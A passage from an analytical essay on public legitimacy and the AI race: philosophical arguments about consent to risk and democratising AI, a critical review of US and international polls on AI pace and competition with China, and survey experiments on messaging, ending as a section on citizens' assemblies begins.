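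Even a good explanation may leave people dissatisfied. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) discusses an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Participants understood the researchers' explanation of how the algorithm worked, but it did not make them think the algorithm was fairer. They did think so when they could discuss and change the result, although 80 percent of the groups changed nothing.

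Wielinga and Buijsman take this as support for their view that having a voice matters even if it does not improve the outcome, because listening to people is part of treating them as equals. They admit that the participants may just have found that the algorithm's division was the best available. People can also feel that a process is fair when it isn't. Still, the experiment suggests that a company's safety report, however well written, may not satisfy people who want some control. Wielinga and Buijsman add that decision-makers must be willing to consider people's needs and must show that they are, so a consultation that the company ignores would not be enough either.

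### Risk without consent

A surgeon needs a patient's permission for an operation with a 5 percent risk of death, even if the operation is well worth the risk. In the earlier example, the two developers began by exposing everyone to a 5 percent risk of disaster without asking anyone. One could argue by analogy that they needed everyone's permission.

But that rule would forbid too much. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death, and no one could drive if each pedestrian had a veto. Driving seems acceptable partly because most people both create this kind of risk and bear it. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher based a theory of liability on this idea. He argued that people owe compensation when they harm others through a risk much greater than the one those others impose on them. Two pilots flying near each other create similar risks for each other, but a pilot flying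 over a house endangers the owner far more than the owner endangers the pilot. Frontier developers likewise endanger the public far more than the public endangers them.

In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A developer could pass this test without asking everyone's permission if the people in danger also share in the benefits. By this test, the extra risk from racing is harder to defend than the risk from AI in general. People may gain a great deal from powerful AI, but when two rivals both cut their precautions to get ahead of each other, bystanders face more danger and at most get the technology slightly sooner.

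Compensation makes sense for the owner of a house under a flight path. Like liability, it works less well for a global catastrophe, because developers may be unable to make up for the harm afterwards. If they cannot, the case for controlling the risk beforehand is stronger.

Lazar is sceptical that people consent to digital services simply by using them, for two reasons. Users who share their data also reveal things about other people, who never agreed to it. And consent means little if refusing is not a reasonable option. Both reasons apply even more strongly to the idea that people have consented to a dangerous AI race by using AI products. A subscriber who accepts a company's terms cannot accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of her neighbours, and they have no way to opt out of living in a world with AI.

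Some people want a form of collective consent instead. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from 2025, demands strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. But a majority cannot literally consent for the minority, and democracy can offer the people who lose a vote at most a fair process. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) hope people will accept that the process behind a decision about AI was fair and well considered, though they do not expect everyone to agree that the decision was the best one.

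A slower pace also affects people who never agreed to it. Someone who dies a year before AI would have produced a cure has lost a lot because others were cautious. Many philosophers think the duty not to endanger people is stricter than the duty to help them, which would give more weight to those who object to the risk. A patient with a year to live could reasonably find that distinction unconvincing, and any fair process would have to hear from such patients too.

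### The case against a public say

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) rejects calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI does not raise the kind of demand for legitimacy that would require this, and that more participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks wider participation would be morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices its supporters care about.

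Some of these objections are more convincing for everyday uses of AI than for the race. If a bank uses an algorithm to reject loan applications, regulators and discrimination law already exist, and a new citizens' panel might add little. A panel would duplicate less existing oversight when a company decides how quickly to train its next model. The government approval of models before release that Sacks attacked, for example, would be a new power. Even fewer institutions could oversee a race between countries.

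The worries about injustice and short-sightedness are harder to dismiss. Participation takes time, and a consultation on a weekday afternoon will attract more retired people than parents with two jobs. Americans discussing the race with China could also easily forget the people it affects in other countries, such as a nurse in Kenya.

Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, without asking the public to take part in more decisions. This is quite close to Dewey's idea of officials who look after the people affected. Someone could agree with Himmelreich and still want a powerful, accountable regulator to limit how fast companies develop AI. His argument counts mostly against setting such limits through mass participation.

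Others object that the public knows too little. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out this case before arguing for a mix of expertise and public participation. Scientists establish facts by testing, not by voting, and much of what people hear about AI exaggerates either its dangers or its benefits. Ter-Minassian's example of expertise overriding public opinion is the COVID-19 lockdowns. But in most democracies, elected governments ordered the lockdowns on the advice of epidemiologists. The experts estimated how fast the virus would spread, and politicians decided how much freedom to give up to slow it.

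Decisions about the AI race can be divided in the same way. Engineers know more than voters about how likely a model is to fail, but they have no special authority on how much danger other people should accept to get a cure sooner. Dewey compared citizens to someone wearing a shoe, who knows that it pinches even if only the shoemaker knows how to mend it.

The division is not perfect, because people who badly misjudge a risk will also misjudge whether it is worth taking. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in two will want a very different policy from someone who thinks it is one in a million, even if they value the same things. AI experts also disagree widely about the danger, so citizens cannot simply adopt the expert view. But they can become better informed before they decide, and citizens' assemblies are meant to help them do that.

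Ter-Minassian also takes up the objection that democracy is too slow. In March 2022, Brazil set up a commission to draft an AI law. The commission worked for more than 240 days, a Senate committee later added 85 amendments, and the bill passed the Senate in December 2024, almost three years after drafting began. In Gan's model, the racing companies get through the whole dangerous period in about half that time.

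The objection that AI companies move too fast for the public to be consulted is serious if the public must decide on each new model, but much less so if citizens set general rules in advance and let officials apply them. The objection is also partly circular, because the companies' present speed cannot be a reason for not asking the public whether they should slow down.

The need for secrecy is a better reason for limiting what companies and governments tell the public. A full account of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals, and details of its design could help a rival country. Lazar accepts that such concerns can sometimes outweigh the duty to explain. But he points out that those in power can explain themselves to elected representatives in a secure setting, as he thinks the military should. AI companies could do the same. Citizens would then have to trust representatives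 who may not be able to share what they heard, and people in other countries would have no representative there.

People who defend the freedom to innovate without permission worry that public control would prevent useful inventions. The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised this position in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Voters can easily imagine what they might lose from a new technology, but find it harder to imagine benefits that do not exist yet.

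Thierer makes an exception when someone can show that an invention would cause serious harm, so much of the dispute is about who has to prove what. If the public must prove that a model is dangerous, it will need information that only the developer has. Even a strong believer in free innovation therefore has a reason to want some disclosure.

The freedom to innovate is also worth less to a company in a race than to an inventor working alone. In the example with two equal developers, both cut corners and ended up worse off, so a rule that held them to the higher standard would have removed a choice and left them better off. Real companies are rarely so evenly matched, and one with a large lead might reasonably see the rule as a burden.

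Finally, ordinary companies do not hold a vote before they launch a product, and there is no good reason for AI companies to hold one for most of theirs, such as an app that suggests recipes. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue for democratic processes in AI, but think they are particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole.

Ordinary companies also lose some of their freedom when their mistakes can ruin people who are not their customers. Seger and colleagues compare AI developers with BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. People on the Gulf Coast expected the government to make sure oil companies drilled safely, but they did not expect to vote on each new well. Most people who want a say in the AI race could settle for similar oversight.

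### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Opponents often use the same word for different things. Seger and colleagues, for example, found four meanings of "democratising AI". The first is making AI easier for everyone to use, which is what Microsoft meant when it promised to put AI into every application. The second is letting more people build AI, for instance by publishing models that anyone can download and change. The third is sharing the profits. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away a meaningful part of their profits if these ever became enormous, for example more than 1 percent of the world's economic output. The fourth is giving more people influence over decisions about how AI is used, developed and shared.

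Landemore and Tang want citizens to help decide how fast companies develop AI. Neither the Townhall columnist nor Trump answers them. The columnist's claim that markets already let people steer technology is about use, and Trump's promise of prosperity for the American people is about something close to profits. A person could have cheap access to every model and a generous share of the profits, and still have no influence over whether the next model is safe.

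These goals can also conflict. Letting more companies build powerful AI spreads control, but in most versions of the 2013 model, extra competitors make the race more dangerous. Citizens who want a safer race might therefore vote for fewer developers. They might also want to restrict who can use some systems. Seger and colleagues describe an AI tool for discovering drugs, which would directly help a fairly small number of researchers but could also help someone design a chemical weapon. A society could limit access to the tool and still make the medicines available to everyone.

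Seger and colleagues think that influence over decisions should come first, because wide access is good only if the people it affects want it. A libertarian could reply that people have a right to use and build software whatever the majority thinks, and the disagreement would then no longer be about words. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, also find that people disagree about what democratising AI means and whether it is desirable. They accept that it may have drawbacks, but argue that several common objections rest on misconceptions.

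The order of these decisions matters because a company can share a model before anyone has asked the public about it. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta at first gave only selected researchers access to the inner workings of its model LLaMA, to prevent misuse. Within about a week, someone leaked them, and anyone could download a copy.

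## What opinion surveys show

Most Americans tell pollsters that it matters for the United States to lead the world in AI, and most also say that AI is developing too fast. Supporters of speed and supporters of caution can therefore each point to a majority. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because pollsters often ask about leading without mentioning the possible downsides.

### How much people want to lead

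In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent answered 6 or more, and 37 percent answered 10. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China took the lead, 72 percent again answered 6 or more. RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a contest their country must win. It initiated the survey itself and funded it from its income and donations.

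That claim is stronger than the answers support, because respondents could answer 10 without giving anything up. People who call something critical may still refuse to sacrifice much for it.

A year later, in June 2026, Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, asked 3,488 adults a similar question. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important. The two surveys can't show whether Americans' interest in the race changed after the previous spring, because they didn't ask the same question on the same scale. Someone who gave RAND a 6 might well have told Pew "somewhat important", an answer that 34 percent chose, according to Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). Including those people brings Pew's total to 77 percent, which could suggest that interest rose rather than fell.

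Both surveys found that men and older people care more about leading in AI. In Pew's, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say so, by 54 percent to 34.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the desire to lead mostly reflects the technology's opportunities, while the worry reflects concern about China in general. Only the worry would count as enmity in the 2013 race model. Someone who wants America to lead because they expect better medicine may not mind much if China develops it first, provided it reaches America too.

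Competing with China also rates poorly when people consider it alongside other AI priorities. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked adults what the US government should prioritise in AI. About 8 in 10 said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

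### How fast is too fast

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls on the pace of AI. All five found a majority for caution, but the size of that majority varied a lot between polls.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | Cautious answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
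| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | AI companies should slow down or stop | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | AI companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems | 77% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

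CBS News and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, but their results differed by 22 points, far more than their margins of error could explain. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason to slow down and a point at which the slowdown would end, so it may have drawn support from people who dislike holding back a technology indefinitely but still want companies to wait for a safety check. Differences between the samples could also explain part of the gap.

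Thinking AI is moving too fast is also different from wanting companies to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll, 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but in a CBS News poll, only 41 percent said companies should slow down or stop. A person could find the pace alarming and still think, as Trump does, that slowing down would be worse.

Most of these questions leave it unclear whether companies or countries are racing. The Harris Poll asked about companies in 2025, and Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77 percent wanted them to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. This fits the suggestion that people have little reason to accept danger so that one American company can beat another, although Harris did not ask about that rivalry directly.

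Polls have found majorities for caution on AI since at least July 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a more cautious approach. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 72 percent preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. Fox News, CBS News and AP-NORC, which have no such campaign to promote, have since found majorities that lean the same way, so the institute did not create its majority through clever wording.

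The wording of the questions may still have made some of the institute's majorities larger. In June 2024, it asked 1,040 people to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the institute had described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so even someone who wanted above all to defeat China could have picked it.

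*The AI Safety Majority*, a later AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, found still higher numbers. In that poll, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. These figures may overstate support, because survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given and an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks.

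### When leading has a price

A trade-off question makes people choose between two goals, such as leading in AI and having stricter safety rules. In December 2025, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly asked 1,001 registered voters such a question for Fox News. Eight in 10 favored careful development to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

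In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might hand the lead to China, whereas Fox had not told people that caution would let China get ahead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority wanted the rules despite this risk. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them.

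Side by side, the wordings explain most of the apparent contradiction:

| Pollster | What people had to judge | Stated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to lead in AI | None | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Risk if fast, perhaps losing ground if careful | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
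| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | Possibly the lead itself | A majority for stricter rules |

In March 2025, Change Research asked both kinds of question in a single survey of 2,299 voters. A majority wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China down, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive.

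This is consistent. Suppose a woman would accept up to a 20 percent risk of disaster to keep China from winning safely, which is an enmity of 0.2 in the 2013 model. She could honestly tell Pew that leading is very important. But she should choose caution if she believes that winning means running a 30 percent risk, and speed if she believes the risk is 5 percent. Her answer to a trade-off question therefore depends on both how much she wants to win and how dangerous she thinks AI is. Neither Fox nor Change Research named a level of risk, so nobody can work out the public's enmity from these polls.

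Older Americans may be more willing to wait for a breakthrough than to let a rival catch up. In the Harris survey, 91 percent of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly even if it delayed breakthroughs, more than in any other generation. Yet when Fox mentioned China, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to choose speed.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in the September poll said the United States needs to develop AI faster than China, and 55 percent said American companies should slow down or stop. These may be largely different people. If 60 percent held the first view, for example, as few as 15 percent of respondents could have held both. Those who held both could have meant that America should slow down but stay ahead, which is roughly Amodei's position.

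Support for caution looks weaker when pollsters state plainly that it could mean falling behind. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico in mid-September 2026. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, between 45 and 51 percent in each country wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, while 31 to 40 percent wanted to continue. In both Canada and Britain, 53 percent would accept falling behind for the sake of safety, as the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported. That is a majority, but far below Fox's 8 in 10. Neither country is in first place, so their citizens also have less to lose by being cautious than Americans do. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, nearly half said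 that the United States must not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

The Fox, Change Research and Politico polls all left out the option of both countries slowing down together, which is the most attractive one in the race models. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey that came closer. In July 2023, American voters who were given arguments for both international and national regulation of AI preferred international regulation by 41 percent to 24. Many people who would refuse to slow down alone might accept a verified agreement with China, though many who like the idea of an agreement might doubt that China would keep it.

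### Who people think is ahead

Published estimates put the United States ahead of China in AI, but only 12 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that their country was more advanced. Thirty-six percent said China was, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead, by 43 percent to 30, but even among Republicans only 17 percent thought the United States was leading. Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to name China, at 36 percent each.

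These beliefs affect how answers to a trade-off question should be read. A voter who thinks China is already ahead sees no lead to give up by accepting stricter rules that "might cost America the lead". Some of the majority that Change Research found may therefore not have thought they were sacrificing anything.

In the same month, another pollster got almost the opposite answer. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) described a poll by Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. (The firm has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs.) Futurism reported that 51 percent of the American respondents said the United States was leading, 24 percent said China was, and 25 percent did not know.

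Those three answers add up to 100 percent, so Public First apparently did not count people who thought the two countries were level. That can explain only part of the difference between the polls, because if everyone who told Pew that the countries were equal had chosen the United States instead, the American share would still have been only 30 percent. The wording may matter more, since Dahlkamp writes of the "dominant" AI power, while Pew asked which country was "more advanced". People could reasonably think that American companies dominate the business but that Chinese technology is better. Either way, anyone who quotes just one of these polls as what Americans believe is misleading their readers.

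Outside the United States, people in Japan, India and Vietnam also most often named America as the leader in AI, while those in the other 11 countries most often named China, though not always by a majority. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts the share naming China in Canada, Britain and France at 40 percent or more. People did not necessarily like the country they thought was winning, and the same poll found that Chinese AI was less trusted, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026).

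Americans had doubts about their position well before the latest Chinese models. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a 2018 survey in which only a minority of Americans called either American or Chinese AI research the best in the world. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that just 15 percent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) contrasts this with 1965, when nearly half of Americans thought they were ahead of Russia in space. But the fall in confidence is probably smaller than those two figures suggest, because predicting the leader a decade from now is much harder than naming today's.

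### Opinion in China and elsewhere

Public First did not poll in China, and there is much less evidence about what Chinese citizens want from the race. OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance or share leadership* (2025) describes a survey on China's place in the world, in which 97 percent of respondents thought their country was in at least a somewhat strong position, but respondents disagreed about whether it should dominate or share leadership. The survey was not about AI. People who prefer shared leadership might be more open to a joint slowdown, but people can want to share power in general and still want to win a particular race.

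Chinese respondents also seem much less worried about AI itself. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78 percent of them thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Axios reported that in a KPMG study published the following year, 86 percent of respondents in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 percent in the United States. People who expect AI to be useful and trust the state to control it have little reason to ask for a slower race. Some Chinese respondents may be reluctant to tell a stranger that they distrust their government, so the true gap in confidence could be smaller.

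Optimism is common elsewhere in Asia too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most hopeful about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. The Kenyan nurse might want a slower race, but a nurse in Indonesia who cares just as little who wins may want AI sooner.

### Whom people want in charge

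In 2020, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked Americans whether scientists should consult the public about research. They reported in The Conversation that only 27.8 percent agreed that scientists should be able to do their work without consulting the public, while 64.6 percent thought the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology. The larger figure is about how technology is used, so it supports Amodei's view that society must have a say in how AI is used better than it supports Lovely's demand for a say in whether to build it.

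Voters disagree about who should regulate AI. When Fox News asked them to choose one regulator in December 2025, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Women and younger voters were among the most cautious about the pace of AI, but they were also the most inclined to let the industry monitor itself.

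Voters look less divided when they can choose more than one regulator. Five months later, Fox asked about each possible regulator separately, and Balara (2026) reported that 54 percent thought the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51 percent said this of the federal government and 39 percent of the states. Gallup found a similar pattern in 2025, when 54 percent wanted the government to make rules for AI companies and 53 percent wanted companies to agree on shared rules, but only 16 percent wanted each company to write its own. The most popular idea, with 72 percent support, was to have independent experts test AI systems for safety.

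Two other results seem to conflict, but both can be true because people may want the federal government to lead on regulating AI without trusting it to do the job well. In early 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were not sure (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) says that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters said they lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

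In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Neither Annenberg nor Fox offered a citizens' assembly as an answer, so we cannot tell from these polls how many people would want one. The results fit better with the more modest demand for a regulator that can stand up to the companies, which even Himmelreich could accept.

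### How strongly people hold these views

Polls give the same weight to someone who thinks about AI every day as to someone who has never thought about it before. In the 15-country Public First poll, just over a third of people ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). That put AI ahead of immigration and energy security, a high ranking for such a new issue, though most people did not choose it. When asked about AI on its own, nearly 8 in 10 American voters told Fox in May that regulating it was extremely or very urgent, but many issues seem urgent when people don't have to rank them against others.

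Some answers are hard to take literally. Across the six countries Politico surveyed, an average of 12 percent agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of them presumably still save for retirement, so they may have been expressing alarm more than making a forecast. Or they may believe it and see nothing they can do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worries about self-driving trucks taking his job, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

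Many Americans also say they know little about AI. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March how much they knew about it, 14 percent said a great deal, 31 percent a good amount, 34 percent just some and 19 percent hardly anything. This is consistent with Lippmann's doubts about how much the public knows. People need some technical knowledge to judge whether a new rule would give China the lead.

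Although people have so little information, their opinions about AI's future were about as stable as their reports of how often they used AI, which they should know. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and summer surveys and compared their answers using a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answer does not help to predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected effect of AI on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI. Annenberg did not run this test on questions about the race with China.

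Opinion can also change quickly when an issue affects people directly. Between the two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

People's behavior can differ from what they tell pollsters. RAND notes that in early 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's American app stores. A few months later, 72 percent of RAND's respondents rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Some of them had probably downloaded the app. They may have seen no connection between a free chatbot and the balance of world power, or thought one more download would make no difference.

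Voting is an even less direct way to act on an opinion about AI, because a voter must choose between whole parties. AP-NORC found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the issue and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better at handling AI. Someone who wants a slower race but sees no difference between the parties on AI has no reason to change their vote over the issue.

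## What happens when people hear arguments: experiments and citizens' assemblies

Polls mostly record opinions that nobody has yet tried to change. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference in the answers to the texts.

### Warning people about an arms race

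In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI ran an experiment of this kind on the race between the United States and China. The 2,000 American adults who took part all read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and that both countries were investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A quarter read nothing else, and the rest also read one of three messages.

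The nationalist message called for more American spending to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The other two messages shared a paragraph warning that the race could cause catastrophic accidents, such as a rapid, automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. The war message also quoted Elon Musk, who thought competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity message quoted Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought researchers could also create AI for the good of the world.

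Everyone then judged the statement that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also judged the statement that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The results come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

| Message | Agreed on military investment | Disagreed on military investment | Agreed on cooperation |
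|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

People leaned slightly towards both policies. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so whether someone wanted more military AI was almost no help in predicting whether they wanted cooperation. Supporting both may be quite sensible. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on making AI safe, the average answer was 48 percent, and someone who thinks a deal is about as likely as not might want to prepare for its failure. The United States and the Soviet Union also spent decades building missiles while negotiating limits on them.

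Only the war message had a detectable effect. It lowered the share of people who agreed with military investment by only 3 percentage points. The average score, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), dropped from about 0.61 to 0.45, a fall of 27 percent. That percentage depends on how the answers are numbered, and on a scale from 1 to 5 the same change would be a fall of less than 5 percent. Zhang and Dafoe wrote in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* that the warning "slightly decreases" support.

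Even this small effect is puzzling, because the common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation and changed nothing. Perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning. Chance may also have contributed to the result. Three messages and two statements made six tests, and even if no message had any effect, six independent tests would produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time.

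Zhang and Dafoe thought better messages would have to explain how the two policies conflict. Readers of the war message were slightly more likely to treat the policies as alternatives, but the correlation in that group was still only −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It took place more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and the message introduced Musk as the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He has since built up one of the competing AI companies, so readers might now take his warning differently.

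It also cannot show how talk of a race affects people, because even the control group read that an arms race was beginning. Testing that would require a group that read about AI with no mention of China. Researchers could run such a test in both countries, since Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people each in China, the United States, Taiwan and six European countries about military AI for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). But later experiments on AI messages have mostly covered other subjects.

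### Good news and bad news

Bad news about AI seems to change minds more than good news. In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read either a short definition of AI or the same definition followed by one of two mock news articles of roughly 400 words. One article was about how AI could bring more accurate diagnoses, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same topics but focused on the risks of errors, surveillance and students who might never learn to write properly.

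On a seven-point scale, the gloomy article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the cheerful one raised it by 0.24. The gloomy article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and made people more inclined to say that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI. The cheerful article had no detectable effect on either opinion.

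This gives some support to Sacks's worry about a "fit of pessimism". But the gloomy article reduced enthusiasm for AI about three times as much as it increased demand for regulation, so a pessimistic public would not necessarily insist on new laws.

Good news about a narrower subject, AI's effects on the environment, can weaken support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 people in the United States positive or negative messages about these effects. The positive messages made people less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. A company that wants to build a data centre therefore has a reason to talk about how AI might reduce emissions.

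The length of a message probably matters too. In an earlier experiment that used single sentences and pictures, support for developing AI was 58 percent with no message, 59 percent after a positive one and 55 percent after a negative one.

The 2024 experiment probably exaggerates the effect one article would have in ordinary life. Participants answered right after reading, before they could forget the article or hear a reply to it. The researchers also dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. Part of the difference between the readers and the control group may therefore come from removing hasty participants only from the readers. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the researchers applied the same rule to both.

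### Choosing between packages of rules

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random. One proposal might have governments write international rules to protect people's safety, while another has technology firms write national rules to promote innovation. Someone who prefers the first could be attracted by any of its three features, but over thousands of choices between random packages, researchers can work out how much each feature helps a proposal.

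Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* to ask 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States who should regulate AI and for what purpose. In December 2025, each person compared nine pairs of proposals, with three pairs each on AI at work, in policing and in war.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This understates their preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, the results imply that about 6 in 10 people chose safety. The preferences for governments over technology firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large, which implies splits of roughly 53 to 47. Citing the study as proof that the world wants international regulation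 therefore overstates a small difference.

People in the two countries leading the race were the least keen on international rules. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. This fits the suggestion that citizens of the competing countries might accept more danger than everyone else would like. But American voters preferred international regulation in the 2023 survey that gave them arguments for both before asking, so they may be open to persuasion.

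Respondents in every country put safety first, although the preference in China was weak enough to be due to chance. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety. People on the political left and right gave similar answers. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, who are the most likely to work in government or at an AI company, cared less about safety than others.

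The experiment included no question about the pace of AI development, and no proposal mentioned losing to a rival. The section on war came closest, because people first read that AI could bring an advantage on the battlefield as well as risks. They still preferred safety about as strongly as they did for AI at work. They might have chosen differently if the proposal had described China, or the United States, gaining the advantage instead.

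Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation, market-led governance and national rules, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. Their conclusion is fair on innovation and, to a lesser extent, on markets. But Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, so favouring national rules does not go against American public opinion.

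### Four days in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly, which can last several days, gives people far more to go on than a mock article.

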